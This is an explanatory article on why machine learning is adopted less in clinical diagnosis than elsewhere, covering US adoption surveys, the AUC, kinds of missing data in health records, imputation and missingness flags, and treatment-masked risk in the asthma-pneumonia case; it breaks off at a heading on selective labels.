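# Missing data, misleading records and tacit judgement: why machine learning is adopted less in clinical diagnosis than in other fields

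## How widely machine learning is used in medicine, and the argument from data

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A program trained on enough labelled photographs of cats, for instance, can recognise a cat in a new photograph. During the 2010s, machine learning became the normal way to recognise objects in images and to choose which films or products a website recommends. Hospitals were slower to adopt it for diagnosis, even though they store enormous amounts of data.

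One explanation for the slow adoption of machine learning in diagnosis is the quality of the data. Medical records omit much of what doctors and nurses notice in person, and some of what the records contain is misleading. Judging this explanation requires knowing what information a diagnostic program has and how slow adoption has been. The adoption figures have changed a great deal since 2020.

### Records, prediction models and the AUC

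An electronic health record is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, diagnoses, orders and bills. If a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, her record for that day might include a sentence typed by the triage nurse, her pulse and blood pressure, a blood test for heart damage, the time at which a doctor ordered that test, a diagnosis code and a bill. Different people make these entries for different reasons, and few make them with a future computer program in mind.

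A prediction model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate the chance of a diagnosis or outcome in a new one. For example, Epic, a vendor of record software, supplies hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To build such a model, developers gather the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. It then estimates the chance for a new patient from the entries in their record.

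The usual grade for that number is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. If $S_1$ is the score of the patient who has the condition and $S_0$ the score of the patient who does not, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

so that a tie counts as half a success. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1.0. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model ranks three correctly, and its AUC is 0.75.

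The AUC does not depend on how common a condition is. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a model that flags 8 of them and a fifth of the healthy patients would have an AUC of 0.8 or a little more, which seems good. But 198 of its 206 alarms would be false.

### What counts as adoption

Adoption means regular use in real work. A rate of adoption means very little without the purpose, because a doctor may use a program to draft a letter to an insurer but never to help with a diagnosis. Most surveys cover "AI", a looser term than machine learning, although nearly everything now called AI depends on machine learning.

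The broadest measure is any use at all. The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest professional body of US doctors, and the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has a headline figure of 81%. That number needs taking apart. It adds together the 72% of physicians who used AI for at least one purpose in their practice and another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The 72% is the better measure, and it is still a steep rise from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (Participation was voluntary and the answers are the physicians' own accounts, so enthusiasts may weigh a little too heavily.)

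Most of this use is reading and writing. In early 2026, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share using it for assistive diagnosis grew much less over the same period, from 12% to 17%.

Lack of interest does not seem to be the reason. The same physicians named both diagnostic ability and work efficiency among the things they most expected AI to improve. Among those who thought assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026, compared with 70% for research summaries.

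The 17% figure could understate or overstate how much physicians use machine learning for diagnosis. A physician who asks a program for the latest research on a rare disease while trying to diagnose a patient may well tick the box for summaries instead of the one for diagnosis. But "assistive diagnosis" could cover anything from a daily tool that reads every scan to a chatbot consulted once a month.

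Adoption is high for risk scores in hospital software. A risk score marks a patient who may deteriorate or soon return to hospital, and staff then have to find out why. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals and found that 71% used predictive AI connected to the patient record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. More than nine in ten of these hospitals had models that predicted inpatients' risks or the course of their health.

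The 71% figure uses a broad definition of predictive AI. Chang and colleagues counted models based on traditional statistics as well as machine learning, including models that predict which patients will miss their appointments. A hospital needs only one model to count as an adopter, and the figure doesn't measure how often nurses or doctors act on the scores. Administrative uses grew fastest. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using it to recommend treatments rose only from 43% to about 45%.

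Adoption also varies widely among hospitals. Of those that belong to a larger system, 86% reported having predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The rate was 90% among customers of the leading record vendor and 50% among other hospitals. Much of this adoption looks like a by-product of buying record software, since 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record vendor.

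In the same round of the hospital survey, 31.5% of hospitals reported having generative AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

Estimates of how many US hospitals have adopted AI depend heavily on the measure used. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) compares three measures. It puts adoption at 27% based on a survey question about AI in hospital operations, 14% based on the presence of staff with AI skills, and 8% based on research publications from people at the hospital. All three are valid measures of adoption, but they don't show how many hospitals use AI for diagnosis.

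### Health care against other sectors

The idea that medicine lags far behind other industries in using AI owes much to one study of job advertisements. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020) searched millions of online postings for jobs that required AI skills, because employers who adopt a technology usually have to hire people who can run it. Under 3% of the hospitals in their data posted any such job between 2015 and 2018. About one health care posting in 1,850 asked for AI skills over the same years, which put the sector barely ahead of construction, according to Radiology Business' *AI adoption is lagging in radiology and the rest of healthcare*. A later preprint, *The Slow Revolution*, applies the same method to 13.8 million hospital postings from 2015 to 2023 and again describes hospitals as far slower to adopt AI than finance or professional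 services.

Job postings are useful evidence of past adoption, but they now miss a large part of the adoption they once captured. Many hospitals get their models from the vendor of their record software, and a hospital that switches on a model in software it already pays for has no need to hire an AI specialist.

Asking businesses directly gives a better measure. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function, which includes uses such as drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that the rates jumped by 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing when the wording changed, so rates from before and after the change cannot be read as a trend.

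Sectors can still be compared within each wording. The older figures below come from TechTarget, a trade publisher, except the rate for all firms, which comes from *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). The newer ones come from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, which draws on an analysis of the Census data by WeWork, an office-space company.

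| Sector | Used AI to produce goods or services, 2025 | Used AI in any business function, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 43.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 36.0% |
| Health care | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| All firms | about 10% | 21.7% |

Health care trails the three leading sectors by a clear margin but no longer trails the economy as a whole. Garcia Luna reports the same pattern in data from a special Census supplement a few months earlier, when roughly 20% of health care businesses used AI, compared with 12% in manufacturing and under 10% in construction, transport and agriculture. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts retail at around 14% in early May, when the national rate was 19.8%.

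Health care's lead of a few points over the average is too small to conclude much from. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, a response rate of around 10%. The survey counts firms, not people, so a practice with two doctors weighs as much as a chain of forty hospitals. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the national figure by employment, it rose from 18% to 32%. Allen points out that the official classification puts drug companies under manufacturing and life-science research firms under professional services. Both are probably heavy users of AI and would raise the health care rate if they were counted in it.

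A bigger difficulty is that the Census figures can show that AI use is no longer unusually low among health care businesses, but not whether anyone uses it to diagnose patients. In the supplement, firms also reported what they used AI for. Across all sectors, the most common answer was sales and marketing, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development, at 45%. A dental practice that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as an adopter on this measure.

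### Devices on the US regulator's list

Software that helps diagnose patients often counts as a medical device, and its maker then needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it in the United States. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The FDA authorised 6 of them in 2015, 65 in 2018 and 335 in 2025.

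Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, or 76%. Cardiovascular medicine has 154, neurology has 76, and no other specialty has more than about 30. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a study of the list up to the end of 2025. It describes the same concentration in image-based specialties, and few devices in many of the specialties that make up much of everyday American medicine.

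The number of listed devices is a poor measure of use, since a device can stay on the list for years without a buyer. It also does not show that the devices benefit patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this route requires no new clinical trials.

As of September 2026, the list also contained no device that uses generative AI, a gap that matters more every year. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess such devices. Physicians who put a diagnostic question to a general-purpose chatbot are therefore using a tool that is not on the list.

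### Where the premise of low adoption holds

The claim that medicine makes little use of machine learning is out of date, at least in the United States, where all of these figures come from. Most physicians use AI for something. Most hospitals use risk scores, although most independent hospitals do not. Health care firms use AI more than the average American firm does.

Machine learning is still adopted less in diagnosis than in other fields. Only about one physician in six uses AI to help decide what a patient has, and that share is growing slowly compared with the paperwork uses. Adoption is also lower than in information, professional services and finance, whichever wording the Census Bureau used. In most specialties outside imaging, the regulator has authorised few devices.

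Any explanation of slow adoption has to account for imaging, which is a partial exception. Companies have brought more than a thousand radiology products to market, despite whatever keeps machine learning out of general practitioners' consulting rooms.

### The argument from data

The explanation that blames the data runs in five steps.

1. **A model learns only from what somebody recorded.** If a nurse types in a pulse of 110, the model has the pulse. If she also thinks that the man looks grey and frightened and types nothing, the model has no trace of it.
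2. **Clinicians act on things that nobody records.** Some of these they could have written down and did not, such as a daughter's remark that her father is "not himself". Others are hard to put into words at all, like an experienced doctor's sense that a patient is very ill.
3. **Part of what the record does contain is misleading.** An entry can be present, and made in good faith, and still point to a false conclusion. A diagnosis code that a doctor enters to justify a test may stay in the file after the test has ruled the disease out.
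4. **Diagnostic models are therefore less reliable than models for other tasks.** A program that sorts photographs works from the same picture that a person would look at. A program that works from the record gets a partial and sometimes distorted account of the patient whom the doctor has met.
5. **Hospitals and doctors therefore adopt them less.** Nobody wants to depend on a tool that misses what a colleague at the bedside would catch.

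Few would dispute that models are limited to their inputs or that records are incomplete, but people disagree about how much this matters. A doctor may notice a great deal that never reaches the record, but if it adds nothing to the laboratory results, leaving it out barely affects the model's accuracy. Likewise, a misleading entry does harm only if the model cannot learn to discount it.

A different objection to inferring adoption from reliability is that reliable tools can go unused for reasons such as liability or payment. Inpatient risk scores draw on the same records as a diagnostic model would, with the same gaps and misleading entries, yet most American hospitals use them. Anyone who accepts the argument from data has to explain why poor records should hold back diagnosis but not risk scores. One possible answer is that more errors are tolerable in a score that only helps a nurse decide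 whom to check first than in a program that names the disease.

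## Missing data: what an empty field in a medical record means

A field in a medical record can be empty for several reasons. The doctor may have seen no need for the test, a nurse may have taken a reading but never entered it, the laboratory may have lost the sample, or another hospital may hold the result. The empty field looks the same in every case, and a prediction model has to handle it somehow.

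How much harm a blank does depends largely on its cause. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness, with names that are easy to misread.

### Three kinds of missingness

Values are *missing completely at random* when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the patient, such as when a technician drops a test tube or a machine breaks. The patients without a result are then a random sample of all patients, so leaving them out shrinks the dataset but introduces no bias.

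Values are *missing at random* when other entries in the record fully explain the pattern of blanks. Suppose nurses measure young people's blood pressure less often than old people's. Young people tend to have lower pressure, so the missing values are lower on average than the recorded ones. But among patients of the same age, average blood pressure is the same for those with a reading and those without, so a developer who knows everyone's age can correct for the gap. The name suggests pure chance, and Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, note that researchers often misunderstand it.

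Values are *missing not at random* when the chance that they are missing depends on the values themselves, even after accounting for all the recorded data. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of how to build clinical prediction models, gives the example of people with high blood pressure, who might get headaches and miss the appointment at which a nurse would have measured it. In hospitals, a value is often missing because it is probably normal. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A doctor who expects a normal lactate doesn't order the test.

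In symbols, let $X$ be the value, $O$ everything else in the record, and $R = 1$ if somebody recorded the value. Then

- missing completely at random: $P(R=1 \mid X, O) = P(R=1)$
- missing at random: $P(R=1 \mid X, O) = P(R=1 \mid O)$
- missing not at random: $P(R=1 \mid X, O) \neq P(R=1 \mid O)$

A developer cannot tell from the record which of the last two conditions holds, because checking would require $X$ for the patients who lack it. The answer also depends on what $O$ contains. If a doctor skips the lactate test because a patient looks well, and nobody records how the patient looks, lactate is missing not at random. If the doctor had typed that impression into the record and the model could use it, lactate might instead be missing at random.

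### What a test order reveals before the result

Informative presence means that the existence of a measurement is evidence about the patient, whatever its result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and doctors order a test for 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the well ones. About 47% of the tested patients are then sick, compared with about 2% of the untested ones.

| | Sick | Well | Total | Share who are sick |
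|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Not tested | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

If 10% of patients have a disease, and doctors order a test for 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the well ones, then a tested patient is about twenty times as likely to be sick as an untested one, before anyone reads a result. A model that used only whether the test was ordered would rank a sick patient above a well one in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. Another 26% of pairs would be ties, which count half, so its AUC would be 0.85. That accuracy would come from the doctors' suspicions, which determined who was tested.

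If the model is then used at a hospital that tests everyone, every patient has an order, so the order predicts nothing and the AUC falls to 0.5. The model would also give each of 1,000 similar patients a 47% chance of being sick, for a total of 470 predicted cases when there are actually 100.

The same effect appears on a large scale in real records. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006, and measured how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests whose results and timing they compared, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered the test) predicted survival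 more accurately than the result.

With so many patients, even a weak association is statistically significant, so the 233 is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between timing and results is stronger evidence because it concerns accuracy. But it is about survival, which is easier to predict from a doctor's general level of worry than a specific diagnosis would be.

The time of a test carries information because hospitals follow a routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A sample drawn at another time may mean that somebody was worried about the patient. Researchers once attributed a daily rise and fall in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of the pattern to the more frequent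 sampling of sicker patients.

Software can also turn a blank into a false value. In Modern Descartes' *Deep Learning on Electronic Medical Records is doomed to fail* (2022), an engineer who had worked on models of medical records recalls that a blood oxygen level of 0% was strongly linked to good health. Nurses had not clipped the sensor to the fingers of some patients who were obviously well, and the software had saved the empty field as a zero. A living patient cannot have such a reading, but a program without knowledge of physiology has no basis for rejecting it. The essay gives no hospital and no figures, so this is only an anecdote, though it fits what Agniel and colleagues found.

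The same engineer's model treated cervical smear tests as a strong sign that a patient would not have heart failure. Doctors stop recommending the test at about 65, roughly the age at which heart failure tends to begin. A record of the test was therefore informative only as a proxy for age, which a model can usually get directly.

This complicates the first step of the argument from data. An empty field is not always a loss of information, because it can reflect a clinician's unrecorded judgement. But what it reveals about that judgement depends on local habits.

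### Why complete records belong to sicker patients

The simplest way to deal with blanks is to leave out the patients who have them. In the example above, that would leave 170 patients, 47% of them sick, to represent a population in which 10% are sick.

Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strongly the amount of data in a patient's record is related to illness. For 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic at a New York medical centre and two affiliated hospitals, they counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order. They measured health by the grade that anaesthetists give before an operation, from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone whose disease is a constant threat to life. The grade is a useful measure here because an anaesthetist examines the patient and can talk to the family,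 so it does not simply reflect how full the record is.

Patients with grade 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients with grade 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. These ratios are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, type of operation and several other differences. A quarter of patients had no laboratory results in that year, and 54% had no medication orders. A study that included only patients with both would exclude most of the healthy ones.

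The pattern holds well beyond surgical patients. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) applied filters for completeness to the records of 12 million patients in seven health systems. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication. In a separate set of insurance claims, most filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female. They also excluded many people whose data were complete. For example, a healthy person who sees no doctor for two years has a short record with nothing missing from it.

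### Filling in the missing values

Most developers prefer to keep patients with incomplete records and fill in the blanks, which statisticians call imputation. The crudest method fills each empty field with the average or median value for that field. Another reuses the patient's last recorded value. More elaborate methods work in three steps.

1. Take the patients who have the value and learn how it relates to their other entries, such as age and heart rate.
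2. Use that relation to estimate the value for each patient who lacks it.
3. Run the prediction model on the completed data as if every value were real.

Some versions repeat the second step many times with a little random variation and average the predictions, so that no single guess has too much influence on the result.

The weakness lies in the first step, because the relation comes entirely from patients whom somebody chose to test. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, worked out exactly what this does to the predictions. Let $Y$ be death in hospital, $Z$ the lactate level, $X$ the routine entries that nearly every patient has, and $S = 1$ if doctors measured lactate. For a patient without a lactate result, filling in amounts to averaging the model's prediction over the lactate levels of measured patients with the same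 $X$:

$$\int P(Y \mid X, Z, S=1)\, dP(Z \mid X, S=1) = P(Y \mid X, S=1)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains lactate and is the risk of death among measured patients with the same routine entries. Filling in a missing lactate value therefore gives an unmeasured patient this risk, and adds no information about why the doctor didn't order the test.

Delord checked the result on 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors had measured lactate within the first day in 50.6% of them. Of the measured patients, 18.4% died in hospital, against 10.3% of the others. A model given filled-in values for the missing lactate levels predicted that about 12.3% of the unmeasured patients would die, overstating their risk by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.18).

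This bias arises when doctors decide whom to test partly from information that the model doesn't use. If they rely only on entries the model also has, the bias doesn't arise, however selective they are. A simulation by Delord confirmed this. In the intensive care data, 78.1% of patients with a lactate result were on a ventilator, against 44.1% of those without one, and the model did not take ventilation into account.

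Still, a model can often predict well despite this bias. Digitale and colleagues took the records of 886 children on ventilators in one intensive care unit and filled every gap. They then deleted values in 15 different ways, varying the amount and kind of missingness, and used what was left to predict whether a child would soon breathe unaided. The amount missing mattered more than the kind. Copying the last value forward generally did best, ahead of much more complicated methods.

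That result makes sense because intensive care staff measure most things every few hours and measure again if they expect a change, so the last value is rarely far out of date. Digitale and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to primary care, where visits can be months or years apart. To build their complete dataset, they also filled some gaps partly by copying neighbouring values forward. This may have slightly favoured the winning method, although it still did best on values that had never been missing.

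Missing data helps explain why, according to the adoption figures, hospitals accept risk scores for inpatients but rarely use machine learning to diagnose. Staff measure inpatients more often than other patients. A patient who comes to a clinic with a new complaint may have almost no recent data on file, and no method of filling in missing values can do much about that.

### Flagging the blanks

A developer can instead flag missing values by adding a column for each measurement, with 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present, and putting any fixed number in the empty field. The model then learns how much weight to give the flag. In the example of 1,000 patients, a flag would lower an untested patient's estimate from 10% to 2.4%. It would also prevent the oxygen mistake, because the model could distinguish a blank from a reading. Some programs built from decision trees get much the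 same effect without a flag by sending patients with a blank down whichever branch reduces the errors most.

The gains from flagging missing values vary a great deal. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) used 30,862 periods when a patient at a Belgian hospital had a catheter in a large vein to predict bloodstream infections over the following week. The flag reached an AUC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in medians and 0.768 for filling in by regression. These differences are small, though the flag was also the quickest method to run.

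*Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* (2026) reports much larger gains from flagging missing values. The flags raised the AUCs of three models from 0.754 to 0.841, from 0.740 to 0.836 and from 0.797 to 0.822. Two of the most useful flags were for AFP and PIVKA-II, blood markers of liver cancer. Doctors look for liver cancer especially in patients with cirrhosis, so these flags probably reflected what the doctors already suspected.

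*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a 2025 simulation of falls among older people over repeated visits, found no overall benefit from flags that mark missing values. However, about half of the yes-or-no values it filled in were wrong, which may have hidden some benefit.

Flags for missing data fail when the reason for the blank changes. Gao and colleagues imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. Blanks that used to mean "nothing to report" would disappear, and the flag would lose its meaning even though the patients were the same. A blank can also mean opposite things in different groups. Among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, a missing cholesterol test may show that a person has lost touch with preventive care, according to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine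 or methamphetamine*. A model that had learned from other patients to treat a missing test as a sign of good health would underestimate these people's risk.

Many developers therefore leave testing patterns out of their models, hoping that the models will work better in new settings. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that this does not work either. They call a change in who gets measured, and when, "clinical presence shift". Even when a model leaves out testing patterns, the values it receives depend on whom doctors test, so a change in testing habits still changes the data.

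Jeanselme and colleagues used the difference between weekdays and weekends at one Boston hospital as a natural experiment. Among intensive care patients who went on to do well, those who arrived at the weekend had fewer tests than those who arrived on a weekday. The researchers trained models on weekday patients and evaluated them on weekend patients. Models that ignored the testing pattern did worse than a model that had also learned to predict when the next tests would be done and which ones they would be. But the change from weekday to weekend is mild compared with a move to another country's hospitals, and the researchers' mathematical argument covers only small shifts.

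### A separate model for each pattern

A more thorough approach is to sort patients by which values they have and fit a model to each group. Suppose age, $Z$, is always on file and a test result, $X$, is sometimes missing. The developer fits two models, which *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* sets out as

$$g\,P(Y=1) = \beta_{0,1} + \beta_{1,1}X + \beta_{2,1}Z \quad \text{if } X \text{ is recorded}$$

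$$g\,P(Y=1) = \beta_{0,2} + \beta_{2,2}Z \quad \text{if } X \text{ is missing}$$

where $g$ is a function that converts a probability to a scale suited to adding up effects. A new patient gets whichever model matches their record. Adding a flag only shifts the estimate for untested patients by a fixed amount, whereas fitting two models also allows age to matter more, or less, when nobody ordered the test.

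*Missing data and prediction* (Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, 2018) showed that this method keeps its accuracy even when values are missing not at random, and that in theory no standard alternative predicts better. In Delord's lactate example, a model fitted to the unmeasured patients would learn from their own death rate and so would not overstate it. This works because hospitals record who died, but it would not work for a disease that only the missing test could reveal.

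Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing data is limited in practice by the number of patterns, which doubles with every measurement that can be missing. Ten tests allow 1,024 patterns. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, ran into this limit when predicting hospital admission for 707 patients from ten signs of long-term physical stress. The patients fell into 16 patterns, the smallest of which contained one person. Separate models performed best on the patients used to build them, with an AUC of 0.72. On patients held back from the fitting, the advantage disappeared, and the models' estimates bore almost no relation to who went into hospital.

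Their data also show how much an assumption about blanks can matter. Three of the ten signs in the stress score were missing for about 99% of patients. The score traditionally counts how many signs are unhealthy, so a missing sign counts as healthy. On that assumption, 20% of the typical patient's signs were unhealthy. If every missing sign were unhealthy, the figure would be 70%.

### How much accuracy comes from testing patterns

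*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) used 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients in Munich with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. From a few weeks of blood tests, the model estimated which of 162 complications doctors would newly record within two years. Only 43.1% of the possible values had been recorded, and the developers filled in the rest.

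The full model had an average AUC of 0.734, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model given only the number of testing days and the period they spanned, without any test results, scored 0.649, achieving well over half of the full model's improvement over guessing. When Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled which test each value belonged to, leaving the amount of testing unchanged, the AUC fell to 0.57. They conclude that their model depends mainly on the results themselves.

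Both findings can be true, because sicker patients have more tests and worse results, so a model can get some of the same information from either. The developers also tried to limit the influence of doctors' suspicions by using only routine tests, averaging repeats from the same day, and filling in every blank so that the model could not see which tests a doctor had ordered. Models built with fewer precautions may well rely more on testing patterns.

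Few developers check whether a change in clinicians' ordering habits would break their model. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review of ten models for child intensive care, warns that ordering behaviour can drive a model's performance as much as the children's physiology does. None of the ten studies took the obvious step of testing its model on patients from later years than its training data.

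### Records split between hospitals

In a fragmented health system, a blank field often means that another provider took the measurement, whereas the blanks discussed so far mostly meant that nobody did.

In Massachusetts, 56.5% of adult hospital visits over five years were by patients who had also been to another hospital. In Indiana, 40.7% of emergency visits over three years were by patients who had also used another health system's emergency department. *Identifying Patients Who Are Likely to Receive Most of Their Care From a Specific Health Care System* gives both figures and reports that University of Washington Medicine's own patients made less than a third of their hospital visits there.

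*Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a single medical record leaves out. It compared the health records of 246,128 volunteers in All of Us, a US government research programme, with their insurance claims from 2011 to 2021, counting diagnoses, procedures and drugs month by month. Of these, 59.4% fell in months when only one source had any data for the patient, so neither source was close to complete. The claims held more than twice as many procedures as the records, while the records held about 50% more drug entries.

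Records split between hospitals also weaken informative presence. Suppose half of the tests in the 1,000-patient example took place at another hospital. The local record would show tests for 40 sick patients and 45 well ones. Sickness among the apparently untested would rise from 2.4% to 6.6%, because 40 sick patients tested elsewhere would appear untested. The AUC of the test order alone would drop from 0.85 to 0.675, even though doctors had ordered the same tests.

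Even within a single national health service, hospitals may keep records in incompatible systems. *Improving data sharing between acute hospitals in England* found that, of 152 National Health Service hospital trusts surveyed in the late 2010s, 23% still used paper records and the rest used systems from 21 vendors. Millions of patients moved between these trusts each year, but the trusts that shared patients most often had made little effort to choose compatible systems.

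## When treatment hides the danger of a disease

A medical record can be complete and correct and still mislead a program that learns from it. Whether a patient survives depends on both the disease and the hospital's care, so the recorded outcome reflects both. Treatment-masked risk can arise when doctors treat patients with a dangerous condition much more intensively than other patients. Those patients may then die less often than the rest, and a prediction model will rate their condition as mild.

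### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to cut costs by identifying people with pneumonia who could safely stay at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Each record included 46 findings, such as the patient's age, breathing rate and whether they had asthma.

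Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on these patients. All eight did well. Among the 30% of patients whom each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. One of the eight produced rules that a doctor could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give as an example the rule that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk.

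On one of the project's datasets, the same program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, reported this with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Doctors regard pneumonia as especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. According to the paper, that care worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other pneumonia patients. In the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

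This explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how the others fared. The low death rate may also have another cause, because the data covered only patients whom doctors had admitted. If doctors admitted people with asthma as a precaution even when their pneumonia was mild, these patients would have died less often regardless of the effect of intensive care. Either way, the low death rate depended on the doctors' caution, which a program that sent these patients home would have removed.

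The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose hundreds of learned weights are very hard to interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might have learned, without anyone knowing, that pregnancy was protective.

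The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a visible weight. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could change that weight by hand. On one of the datasets, the regression model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

In at least one documented case, misleading patterns in hospital data kept a machine learning model out of use. The neural networks were more accurate than the model that replaced them, but the researchers rejected them because they had no way to check what else the networks had learned.

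### How an accurate model can cost lives

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, all in intensive care, and 1,000 without asthma, all on ordinary wards.

| | Care received | Deaths | Deaths if all had ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | Intensive | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | Ordinary | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

A model trained on these patients would estimate a 5% risk for those with asthma and a 10% risk for the others. Both estimates are correct, and they would stay correct as long as the hospital kept treating patients the same way. But if the hospital used the estimates to decide who could do without intensive care, it would move the asthma patients to ordinary wards, and 200 of them would die instead of 50.

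The model answered a different question from the one the hospital was asking. Let $Y = 1$ if the patient dies, let $X$ be what the record contains, and let $Y_t$ be what would happen to the patient under treatment $t$. Then in general

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) \neq P(Y_t = 1 \mid X)$$

The left-hand side is the share of similar patients who died under whatever care their doctors chose. The right-hand side is the share who would die if all of them received treatment $t$. For the asthma patients, with ordinary care as $t$, the left-hand side is 5% and the right-hand side is 20%. The two sides are equal if everyone already receives $t$, or if the choice of treatment makes no difference.

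Whether the pneumonia model needs repair depends on its use. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, because they want to know how many customers will die given the care they normally get and are not deciding whom to treat.

Adding the treatment to the model's inputs would not solve the problem. No asthma patient in the example received ordinary care, so the 20% does not appear in the data. Sending some asthma patients home to collect the missing data would be unethical, as Caruana's 2017 slides note.

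### Selective labels

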